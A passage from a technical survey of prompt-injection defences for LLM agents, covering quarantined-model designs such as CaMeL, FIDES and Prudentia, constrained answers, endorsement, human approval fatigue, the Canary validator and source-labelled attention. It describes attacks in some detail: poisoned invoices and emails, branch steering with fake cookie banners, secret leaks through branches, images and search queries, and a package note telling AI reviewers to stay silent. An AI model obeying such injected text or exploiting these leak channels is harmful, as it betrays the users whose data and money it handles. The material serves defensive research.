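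These examples illustrate a general distinction. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solves it for every possible state of the data, such as every possible mailbox. (A variable's name counts as the same argument whatever the variable contains.) Otherwise the task is data-dependent. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is d, and D is the set of possible states, the task is data-independent when

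⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Forwarding and summarising are data-independent. The meeting task is data-dependent, because the agent must call the calendar if and only if the mailbox contains a meeting request.

How often this matters depends on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and found that 5 per cent of office tasks, 10 per cent of travel tasks, and about 43 per cent of banking and chat tasks were data-dependent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model would not be enough.

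For such tasks, the FIDES planner can open a variable and read all of it, but this taints the context. Prudentia tries to limit the damage by telling the planner the labels and policies in advance. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. This might lead it, for instance, to send an email before reading the file.

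### CaMeL's fixed program

Keeping the planner's context clean protects its choice of steps but not the values used in them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found in his pattern. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document using the address in the meeting notes, and the planner has the quarantined model extract that address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the planner's steps exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

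In DeepMind's CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever the program needs untrusted text read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two tags that the interpreter keeps on every value. The sources tag records where the value came from, and the readers tag records who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function written for that tool checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

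In Bob's case, the sources tag shows that the address came from the meeting notes. If the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter can ask the user to confirm the address. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the email without asking. A policy can also use the readers tag to block sending the document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison worries that users who are asked constantly will approve everything.

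CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any untrusted text arrives, so the quarantined model's output can't add steps to it. The output can still determine which of the existing steps run. For the meeting task, the program could use an "if" statement to create an event when the answer is yes. CaMeL couldn't handle an emailed to-do list, because the planner would have to write the steps without knowing what the list contains. FIDES chooses its steps one at a time, so its planner can read the list and then choose what to do next, though reading it taints the planner's context.

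Branches can also leak secrets, as in the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's label tracking, and an attacker can use the quarantined model to cause such a leak. Dongol (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to analyse 25 small example agents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. In one of them, the quarantined model reads the user's private notes along with an attacker's email, and the program sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. The email can make that answer depend on the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags such dependencies. The number of times a loop runs can also reveal a secret, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

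Software can check a fixed program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts the program into a model of every path it could take and marks where each value would come from. One of its rules forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients. Suppose a program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address there and then sends a message to that address. The checker can reject this program before the agent fetches any messages. The checker then describes the offending path to the planner, which can rewrite the program.

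*SPA* also checks plans in advance but doesn't let the planner revise a rejected one, because an unsafe plan could change little by little until it passes. CaMeLoT's retries seem reasonable if the planner has read only trusted material, since an attacker couldn't have influenced the rewriting. *SPA* makes the harsher assumption that a malicious tool's description may contain planted instructions.

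*SPA* also extends the split to results that an agent saves for later. In its example, an agent retrieves a supplier's invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. The planner receives only a description of the saved invoice. The interpreter fetches the account number while the plan is running, and the number keeps its untrusted label, so the policy can stop the payment.

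### Two agents with different permissions

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the work between a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent has all the user's permissions and receives names such as #DATA0 in place of untrusted results. If it needs information from a result, it starts an untrusted agent to read the result. For example, a user might ask for an email to somebody with the date and location of a conference. The trusted agent finds the conference's web page and has an untrusted agent fill in two fields, date and location. It then puts the names of the two answers into the email.

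Each agent has its own access token, a credential that online services check before they let a program do something. By default, the untrusted agent's token permits nothing. The system starts a new untrusted agent for every query and gives it only the data and the names of the fields. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even the field names could reveal a little about the user's affairs, but an attacker has no control over them.

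The system warns the user when an untrusted value is about to enter an operation that the untrusted agent couldn't perform itself. Under the default settings, the conference email, the Project X summary, and any final answer that contains untrusted text would all trigger a warning, even though the user chose the summary's recipient. FIDES can let all of these through, because its policies can treat the body of a message differently from its recipient.

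Each warning shows the text, its source and where it is about to go, and the user can choose to trust that source from then on. This is much better than just asking for permission. But an assistant that mainly handles email would produce a lot of warnings, a problem Kim and colleagues concede for strict settings.

For data-dependent tasks, the trusted agent can ask to read untrusted text as an instruction. Suppose the user wants to install a program by following a guide on the web. The system shows the user the instructions it extracted from the guide. If the user approves them, the system adds them to the trusted agent's context as trusted text. This works only if the user can recognise a malicious installation script, and many users can't.

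### Microsoft's settings and looser designs

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, includes FIDES as an experimental Python feature. The most important setting, `auto_hide_untrusted`, is on by default and replaces untrusted results with variable names. The main model can pass a variable to the quarantined model or open it with a tool that logs the access. If a developer turns the setting off, the main model reads the raw text, and the agent relies on policy checks alone.

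By default, calls to the quarantined model return placeholder text until developers choose a model. If developers forget to label a tool, the framework treats its results as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as secure by default, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. For example, if a tool that reads salary files has no label, the framework treats the salaries as public.

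Microsoft's guide is also inconsistent about summaries. In one passage the main model reasons over the quarantined model's summary, but in another the summary goes back into storage as an untrusted variable. Storing it is safer, because an injected instruction can survive summarisation.

Other designs from 2026 relax the division into two models. In the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, the agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted content, instead of relying on a permanent quarantined model. The copy returns a value from a closed set and disappears, and the original agent's label stays the same. A hijacked copy can still return a false value from the set. The copy also inherits everything in the original agent's context, and discarding it doesn't undo actions such as sending an email, so the program has to check the copy's tool calls as well.

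*Twin Agent* (2026) uses an exploring agent to read untrusted material and send short hints to the agent with the tools. This suits jobs such as programming, where the next step often depends on what a file contains. In tests, the design prevented many attacks and preserved much of the agent's usefulness, and developers can adjust the balance by changing how much information the hints may contain. But the agent with the tools still reads the hints, and the design doesn't formally guarantee that a hint can't contain an attack.

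### What the quarantined model must lack

The quarantined model must have no tools. If it can send email, for example, an attacker can use a hostile message to make it do so, and separating it from the main model won't prevent the attack. It must also have no network access, secrets in its prompt or memory shared between calls, because an attacker can exploit those too.

A call to a language model can't open a network connection by itself, so the rule about network access applies to the program that handles the answer. If the program displays an image from an address that the model wrote, private data in the address can leak, as in the attack on ChatGPT's desktop app. A link can leak data in the same way when the user clicks on it. Willison therefore bars a model that may see both untrusted text and private data from producing links or images to outside sites.

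An agent can leak a secret even if it only has permission to read web pages. In another of Dongol's examples, injected code reads one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on the secret. The attacker learns the secret by checking which page the agent requested. Kim and colleagues let developers give the untrusted agent public tools such as web search. This could expose a private email that the agent is reading, because the agent can put the email's contents in a search query.

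Secrets in the quarantined model's prompt can leak through the planner's actions. Dongol analyses an agent that gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. The model should base the reply on the email, but the attacker can manipulate it into copying the notes. If the program labels its values, it marks the reply as private and blocks it, even if the reply doesn't contain the notes. It would be better to leave the notes out of the prompt whenever the task doesn't need them.

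The same problem arises when one call summarises ten emails, because a hostile email shares a prompt with nine private ones and can distort what the model writes about all of them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a "map-reduce" pattern that avoids this. To find a month's invoices, for example, the program makes a separate model call for each file, and each call returns only whether that file is relevant. A hostile file can still be wrongly included, but it can't affect the answers about the other files.

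Shared memory lets an attack persist beyond the call in which the model read it. If the quarantined model keeps its conversation history, a hostile email can change how it reads a legitimate one later. Write access to the planner's variables is worse. Dongol gives the example of an agent that plans to return an email to its sender. Without making a tool call, the injected code replaces the stored email with a secret, which the agent then sends as planned. The secret stays safe if the code can change only a temporary copy of the variables.

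The controller should start every call with an empty history and put the answer in a new variable. Microsoft's quarantined model mostly follows these rules. It has no tools, each call is a single exchange, and the prompt contains only the request and the variables the main model selected. The developer still has to keep secrets out of those variables and make sure no program loads links or images from the answer.

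### Hiding content compared with dropping it

A program can also remove untrusted content altogether, as GitHub's integrity filter does. Willison describes a stricter version called the action-selector pattern, in which an agent can trigger tools but never receives their results. Such an agent could open a web page for the user but couldn't answer a question about it. Another pattern removes text after use. A sales chatbot might turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message, along with any injected request for a discount, before the model writes a reply.

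Dropping the hostile Project X email protects both the planner and the summary. If the program sends the email to a quarantined model instead, the attacker can't redirect the summary but can still put a false progress figure into it. Dropping the email also avoids the need for a second model.

The disadvantage is that honest content with the same label, such as a client's genuine report, disappears along with the attack.

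An agent can use variables without a quarantined model, passing text along without any model reading it. When Costa and colleagues limited an agent to this in AgentDojo, no injection succeeded, even with policy checks turned off. But the agent failed many ordinary tasks because it couldn't summarise or search the text in the variables.

How best to handle untrusted content depends on what the task needs from it. A program can safely drop an email if trusted fields show that it has nothing to do with Project X. An attachment that the user wants to forward can stay in a variable. The quarantined model is necessary only when the task requires interpreting the text, and each use gives an attacker another chance to supply a false answer.

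### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting the planner from the quarantined model can work even for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, and the right place to click depends on what is there, but the situations that an agent meets on a screen are predictable enough for the split to work.

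The planner writes a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the current screenshot. Another isolated model call checks the description against a condition from the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and answers yes or no. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch. If the branch contains a click, the quarantined model supplies the coordinates.

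These plans are much longer than those for ordinary tools. An average plan has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of the steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given attempt. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, an agent that used a small open model for vision completed 51 of 339 tasks on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts.

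Planning once also uses fewer tokens than planning at every step. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner before each action.

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding new steps, but the attacker can still influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the quarantined model finds the fake one, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website.

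The researchers tried two defences, one that compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that asks a different model to confirm the result. The fake banner got past the code check when the advertisement used a format that let it imitate a real cookie notice. Advertisements with specially altered pixels got past both checks, even at a setting that produced many false alarms.

Policies on tool calls are hard to apply to clicks. A program can check the recipient of an email before a tool sends it, but a click has only a position on the screen. The same click might close a banner, delete a file or open a hostile site. To trigger a bank transfer, an attacker would probably have to deceive the quarantined model several times in ways that fit the plan, but a single false set of coordinates is enough to send the agent to the wrong website.

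## How untrusted data can be given more trust

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix the bugs that strangers have reported in a public code repository. The reports are untrusted, so the program hides them from the planner. Placeholders don't help, because no tool can turn an unread report into a patch. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that the planner would have to guess what is broken, which is hopeless in a repository with thousands of files. If the planner reads the reports instead, its context becomes untrusted and the trusted-action policy blocks the patch.

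Some tasks, such as paying an invoice or acting on a customer's complaint, depend on something an outsider wrote. If trust labels can only get stricter, the agent can't finish these tasks. Endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted, lets it do so. A designer might justify endorsement because the data is too small to carry an attack, a person has looked at it, or another program has checked it.

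### Restricting the answer to a fixed form

A quarantined model that can write freely can repeat an attacker's instruction. Constrained decoding prevents this. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Under constrained decoding, the program first rules out every token that would break a given format. If the format allows only "yes" and "no", the model returns one of those two words whatever the email contains.

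Costa and colleagues order formats by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

Costa and colleagues add the format to the label, so that an answer might be labeled (untrusted, public, yes or no). When two pieces of data are combined, the result takes the looser of the two formats. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no, as the meeting task required, and still refuse untrusted free text. But they left constrained decoding out of the agent they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

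In the calculus by Garby and colleagues, the program changes the label itself. Their example is an agent that acknowledges incoming mail. A quarantined model sorts each email into a category, and the program maps the answer to one of a few known tags and endorses that tag. The agent can then use the tag as the subject of its reply, which the system would otherwise refuse.

The list of choices has to come from a trusted source. If a planner asks which of ten subject lines written by strangers is the most urgent, the answer may well contain an instruction. Returning the line's number instead avoids this. The format should also include a value for failure. *SPA* tells its quarantined model to return an explicit failure value, where the format has one, if the material doesn't contain the answer. Without that option, a model asked whether an order arrived complete must guess when the email doesn't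 mention it.

### Counting bits

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own abilities, notes that this limit holds no matter how much the model read before choosing. Over several answers, the limits add up:

total ≤ log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₘ

Suppose the email assistant has five messages about Project X. It asks the quarantined model whether each one reports a delay (five bits), which of six statuses best describes the project (2.6 bits), and which of eight team members should follow up (three bits). The total is 10.6 bits, or 1,536 combinations of answers. An attacker can only steer the agent to one of those 1,536 outcomes. A twenty-word summary, even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, could carry about 200 bits.

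The total amount of information in the answers matters because a planner can ask many small questions. Eight yes-or-no answers can spell out one character, so a long series could rebuild an entire instruction. An integer without an upper limit can also encode text of any length, although Jacob and colleagues count integers as safe because a number can't be a command. A planner is unlikely to decode such a number by accident, so the more realistic danger is that a hijacked model hides a secret in a number that the agent then sends out.

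*L3M* uses the same arithmetic to limit leaks. One part of the system prepares a menu of N options using only public material. A second part, which can read secrets, returns only its choice from the menu, so at most log₂ N bits of the secrets get out.

A program can also keep a running count of how much untrusted data has influenced it, and stop when the count gets too high. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that counts the bits of influence each run receives from untrusted data, and keeps a separate count for feedback. On one set of tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence. *Trident* estimates the effect of capping both counts at 32 bits by replaying the runs. With GPT-4.1, the cap lowered the completion rate under attack from 54.2 to 49.0 per cent, and the success rate of attacks that no user reviewed from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent. With other models, it lowered the completion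 rate by 8 to 15 percentage points.

That is a poor tradeoff. Nineteen bits allow more than 500,000 combinations of answers, so a cap loose enough for ordinary work can also let a well-chosen lie through. The cap is better suited to stopping long smuggled messages.

### Three agents that use restricted answers

Jacob and colleagues built three agents whose planners receive only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists.

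| Agent and model | What the quarantined model returns | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Meeting scheduling, GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and file and line numbers | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

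The shopping and scheduling agents lost no performance, because their planners need only a few numbers or time slots. Bug fixing suffered because the reporter's explanation matters. To recover some of the loss, the researchers had a planning agent write three repair plans without seeing the bug report. A quarantined judge that had read the report then returned only the number of the best plan, which is less than two bits of information. The defended agent still failed on about a third of the bugs that the undefended one could fix.

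Designing these formats takes work. The team settled on a format for the bug-fixing agent only after considerable testing, and a general-purpose assistant would need many formats.

### When the short answer is false

A restricted answer can still be wrong, and Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent deception. For example, an agent might pay a supplier once a quarantined model has answered yes to the question "Does this email confirm that the goods have arrived?" Although the answer is only one bit, a wrong yes can release the whole payment.

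A fraudster can get that yes by putting an injected instruction to answer yes in the email, or by simply stating that the goods have arrived. In the second case the quarantined model makes no mistake, since the email does confirm the delivery. A more robust model would therefore stop only the first kind of fraud. For this reason, a policy shouldn't admit every one-bit answer just because one bit is small. The same bit is harmless if it only moves an email into a folder.

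*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied the problem in security monitoring, where a language model reads log files that may contain an attacker's text. Injections succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on average with a simple prompt and 11.8 per cent with constrained output. When the model had to recommend a response to a confirmed attack, a successful injection made it recommend no action. One kind of injection, which gives the model a false persona, still worked 20 per cent of the time under the strongest defence. These results are for GPT-4o-mini, and newer models would probably resist better, but "no action required" would still be a valid answer in any output format a designer would choose.

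Combining many untrusted answers gives a more trustworthy result when the answers come from different people. The shopping agent takes the median score over all of a product's reviews, so one hostile review barely changes the result. A seller who writes most of the reviews can still control the median.

### Endorsing data and approving actions

Most agents that involve a person show the user an action, such as a payment or an email, and ask for approval before taking it. Endorsement comes earlier and determines whether the agent may treat a piece of text as trusted. The approval labels that maintainers put on GitHub issues are endorsements of this kind.

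Prudentia, the agent by Kolluri and colleagues, can ask the user to endorse the contents of a hidden variable before its planner opens it. If the user agrees, the program relabels the text as trusted, and the planner reads it without tainting its context. If the planner opens the variable without asking, the context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve every later call that the trusted-action policy would block.

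Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after interrupting the user once instead of ten times.

Endorsing data sometimes interrupts the user more than leaving it untrusted would. In one test, the user asked how many appointments there were on a certain day and wanted a password-reset link from a recent email. The planner determined that it wouldn't need to take any consequential action after reading these texts, so it opened them without endorsement, let its context become untrusted, and finished without interrupting the user.

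Endorsing the to-do list email saves the user from approving ten actions separately, but the user then sees only the email's text, not each action in its final form with the recipient or the amount filled in. If an attacker has added an eleventh item near the bottom and the user misses it, the agent will carry it out without asking again.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memories, describes a similar risk. After one careless confirmation, a poisoned summary can mislead the agent's reasoning and affect what it sends to its data tools. Optional settings limit which tools may use the endorsed data, but they don't tie the user's consent to one complete transaction. Doing so for a payment would require the user to approve the amount and the recipient together.

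Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues decided that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each call that would release any.

### How often Prudentia needs help

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on people. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that don't comply with the policy and so need a person. Then, for a set of tasks:

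- Intervention load = the sum of v(τ) over the tasks that the agent completes.
- Completion within k = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 10 interventions, and fails the fourth. The load is 11 interventions. Completion is 25 per cent within 0 interventions, 50 per cent within 1, and 75 per cent within 10. If the user could replace the ten approvals with one endorsement, the load would fall to 2, and completion within 1 intervention would rise to 75 per cent.

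The second measure corrects an unfair comparison in earlier tests. Those tests counted only the tasks that a protected agent completed without a person's approval, but let an undefended agent do anything, which amounts to giving it unlimited approvals. Kolluri and colleagues instead assume that every agent must ask a person whenever it can't show that a consequential call is safe.

On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks unaided. Label tracking alone raised this to 35.5 per cent, because the program could let some actions through without asking. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text, reached 50.1 per cent, and Prudentia reached 59.1 per cent. The difference between FIDES and Prudentia depended heavily on the model.

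| Model | Intervention load, FIDES | Intervention load, Prudentia | Completed unaided, FIDES | Completed unaided, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

In the paper's headline results, Prudentia had a load up to 1.9 times lower than that of FIDES, with o4-mini, and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks unaided, with o3-mini. The gains with GPT-5, which appear only in an appendix, are much larger, at 5.7 times and almost 16 points. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures. Prudentia's planner has to foresee which actions will follow once it has read a text, and GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that isn't a reasoning model, was probably not good enough at this.

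Part of the improvement comes from leaving variables closed when the task doesn't require reading them. The choice between endorsement and approval matters most for data-dependent tasks, where Prudentia reduced the load by up to 2.5 times. Because of the extra planning, Prudentia cost roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much per task as FIDES with GPT-4o.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites containing planted injections. Prudentia needed no interventions with any of four models, and no attack succeeded. An agent that asked before every consequential action averaged between 1 and 3.7 interventions per task. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the planner can do without reading any untrusted text. The result shows how well hiding untrusted text works for simple tasks, but it doesn't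 test endorsement.

### Whether people notice

These measurements assume that the person always answers correctly. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate what an approval request displays, and leave the design of the interface to future work.

People also get tired of being asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent was running, and none had users label data by trust. (GitHub's integrity filter, which does rely on maintainers' labels, entered public preview two months later.)

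Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show how often users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and in each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

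Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its own classifier, and testers in an artificial project have less to lose than people working on their own code. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, so an agent can't rely on a person to catch attacks just because it asks for approval.

Asking for approval less often should help, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cautions that fewer requests are an improvement only if the ones that remain are the ones that matter. People may take larger decisions more seriously, as Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. However, they may just disagree with plans more often, and reading a plan is different from checking a stranger's email for malicious instructions.

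The evidence on spotting traps is discouraging. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had manipulated. In one task, a hidden instruction in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything odd when they had seen a single warning at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 per cent. (The paper gives two different breakdowns of how many people saw each kind of warning, so these differences are less certain than they look.)

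Participants were judging the agent's work and had not been asked to inspect the source. A user who receives an endorsement request at least knows that the text is suspect. But if the request shows the CV as it would look on paper, white text on a white background stays invisible, and the user endorses something they have never seen. *PerMIT* therefore ties the endorsement to the exact data shown on the decision screen, never to a preview. This exposes hidden text, but the raw contents of a long web page are so tedious that few people would read to the end. Endorsement seems most reliable for something short, such as a date or a delivery address.

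An organisation can test whether people check proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve and how often they refuse, and occasionally planting a wrong proposal that the system will block even if the person accepts it.

### What a validator must be independent of

A third option is to have a program determine whether untrusted data should be given more trust, since software doesn't get tired. Such a validator is useful only if the attacker can't control what it relies on.

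A program could check that the invoice number and bank account in the supplier's email have the right format, but a fraudster can easily supply a valid account number. A better validator looks up the order in the company's own records, confirms with the warehouse's system that the goods arrived, and takes the bank account from the list of approved suppliers. The email then determines only which order is chosen. With sixteen open orders, that is four bits of information, and every possible outcome pays a real debt to an approved supplier, though an attacker might still get one paid early.

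This validator works because its evidence comes from outside the email. It must also be independent of the agent that has read the email. If that agent can choose the validator, write its question or keep retrying until the check passes, the attacker can do the same through the agent. In robust declassification, the same requirement applies to the release of secrets.

Many claims can't be checked against a record, so designers tend to have another language model judge them. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because text that fools the agent may also fool the judge. They add that even models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data. They conclude that people must stay involved, because only the user knows what the user wants.

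Anthropic's later experiment weakens that conclusion for plainly dangerous commands, on which the classifier did far better than people. The argument still holds for decisions that depend on facts nobody has written down. For example, no classifier can tell from an email whether the user meant to accept a supplier's new terms.

### GitHub Next's Canary

GitHub Next's *Canary* describes a validator built from language models. The validator reads an untrusted item, such as a proposed change to a software package, and decides whether a more powerful agent may see it.

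1. A written policy defines what counts as harm. One policy looks for text that tries to steer the agent, and another for malicious behaviour in a software package.
2. An optional quick check can block obvious cases.
3. Three detectors, each a language model without tools, read the item and return "harmful" or "harmless".
4. A coordinating program counts the votes. Two matching votes decide the outcome, and if the votes are missing, malformed or inconclusive, the program blocks the item.

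The choice of policy matters because an item can pass one and fail the other. In GitHub Next's example, a change to a package adds a script that runs during installation, along with a note asking AI reviewers not to mention it. The first policy covers the note and the second covers the script.

GitHub Next tested Canary in June 2026 on 400 changes to Python packages and 190 records of agent conversations, some of which contained an injection. Half of the 590 items were harmful.

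| Detectors | Harmful items missed, of 295 | Harmless items blocked, of 295 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini | 4 | 3 |

These results are good, and far better than those of the testers who approved commands by hand. But the harmful items came from existing collections and weren't written to get past Canary. The best trio missed 1.4 per cent of them. At that rate, an attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

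The detectors meet part of the test for independence. They have no tools, they come from different companies, and the powerful agent can't influence their votes. But their only evidence is the attacker's text. An attacker can aim an injection at the detectors themselves, and one that fools two of them gets through. GitHub Next says it still has to study failures shared between model families.

Canary is therefore a sensible filter to put in front of an agent, but passing it isn't a good reason to relabel an email as trusted. The fraudster's message that the goods have arrived contains no instruction or code, so Canary could correctly classify it as harmless under both policies. An agent that then trusted the message would pay for goods that never arrived.

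## Marking the source of text inside the model

Isolation and endorsement both control what the planner may read. Another approach lets one model read everything and tries to make it weigh each passage by its source. An agent that did this well could read a stranger's bug report in full, use the description of the fault, and ignore any instruction in it to publish the repository's passwords. It would need no placeholders or fixed answer forms.

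This approach could also handle tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that designs such as CaMeL rule out these tasks.

### Delimiters, hierarchies and structured queries

In the oldest method, developers put markers around outside text and use the prompt to tell the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker can type a fake closing marker, so later versions use a random string as the marker and change it with each request. That stops the forgery, but the model may still follow an instruction inside the genuine markers.

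Developers then began training models to behave this way instead of asking them to. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reviews the main methods. The instruction hierarchy ranks system messages above the user and the user above tool results. StruQ (structured queries) puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt and fine-tunes the model to obey only the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction over answers that follow it. ASIDE changes how the model represents tokens internally, so that instructions and data occupy different regions.

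These methods help against fixed attacks. *Origin Is All You Need* compared them on Llama 3 8B. Delimiters cut attack success from 32.5 to 11.7 per cent on one test set but only from 24.1 to 22.4 per cent on another. SecAlign kept attack success at 2 per cent or below on three sets and at 6.9 per cent on the fourth. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that delimiters lowered attack success on all five models tested, though they could reduce usefulness by as much as 18.3 points.

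### A transformer that receives source labels

In all the methods that rely on markers, the model learns about a passage's source from tokens in the prompt. Zhang, Huang and Gu, who wrote *Origin Is All You Need*, supply the source separately. The program gives every token a "ring" number:

- Ring 0 is the system message.
- Ring 1 is the model's own earlier output.
- Ring 2 is the user's input and any other content the operator permits.
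- Ring 3 is untrusted outside content.

An attacker who writes "system message" in an email doesn't change the email's ring number.

The ring number enters the transformer in two places. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The design adds a second embedding for the ring:

x = E(token) + α · E(ring)

Here α is a scale that the model learns, so that later processing doesn't drown out the ring signal.

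The ring number also affects attention, the step in which each token draws information from other tokens. For a token i and an earlier token j, the model calculates a score for how much i should draw from j. The design adds a number that depends only on the two rings:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(ring i, ring j)

The first part is the ordinary score, where q and k are lists of numbers that the model derives from the two tokens and d is the length of each list. B is a table of sixteen numbers shared by all the layers. Before the safety training, the researchers set B to a large negative number, −δ, where a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to one in ring 3, and to zero everywhere else. Because attention weights are exponential in the score, this multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^−δ before the weights are rescaled, or about 1/22,000 when δ = 10. Ring 2 needs the restriction too,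 because an injected instruction could otherwise influence the user's text that comes after it and, through that text, the answer.

The model first trains on 105,000 examples of ordinary tasks with ring numbers attached. It then trains on 60,200 further examples, of which 24,079 contain a planted instruction in ring 3. The correct answer to each of these 24,079 is the same as it would be without the planted instruction.

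The researchers also ran two white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change of wording affects the answer. GCG repeatedly swaps tokens in a suffix to make the model more likely to follow the injection. NeuExe uses a similar search to find a trigger that makes the model carry out an accompanying instruction. Each attack ran for 2,000 steps. The table gives attack success on Llama 3 8B.

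| Test | Undefended | Same safety training, no ring components | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections similar to the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| An unfamiliar test set (DataSentinel) | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| GCG | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Training alone protects the model nearly as well as training with the ring components against familiar attacks, but the components improve protection against unfamiliar and optimised ones. Setting B to zero in the finished Llama model raised attack success to between 68 and 90 per cent, far above the rate for the undefended model, so the finished model's resistance to attacks depends mostly on the attention table.

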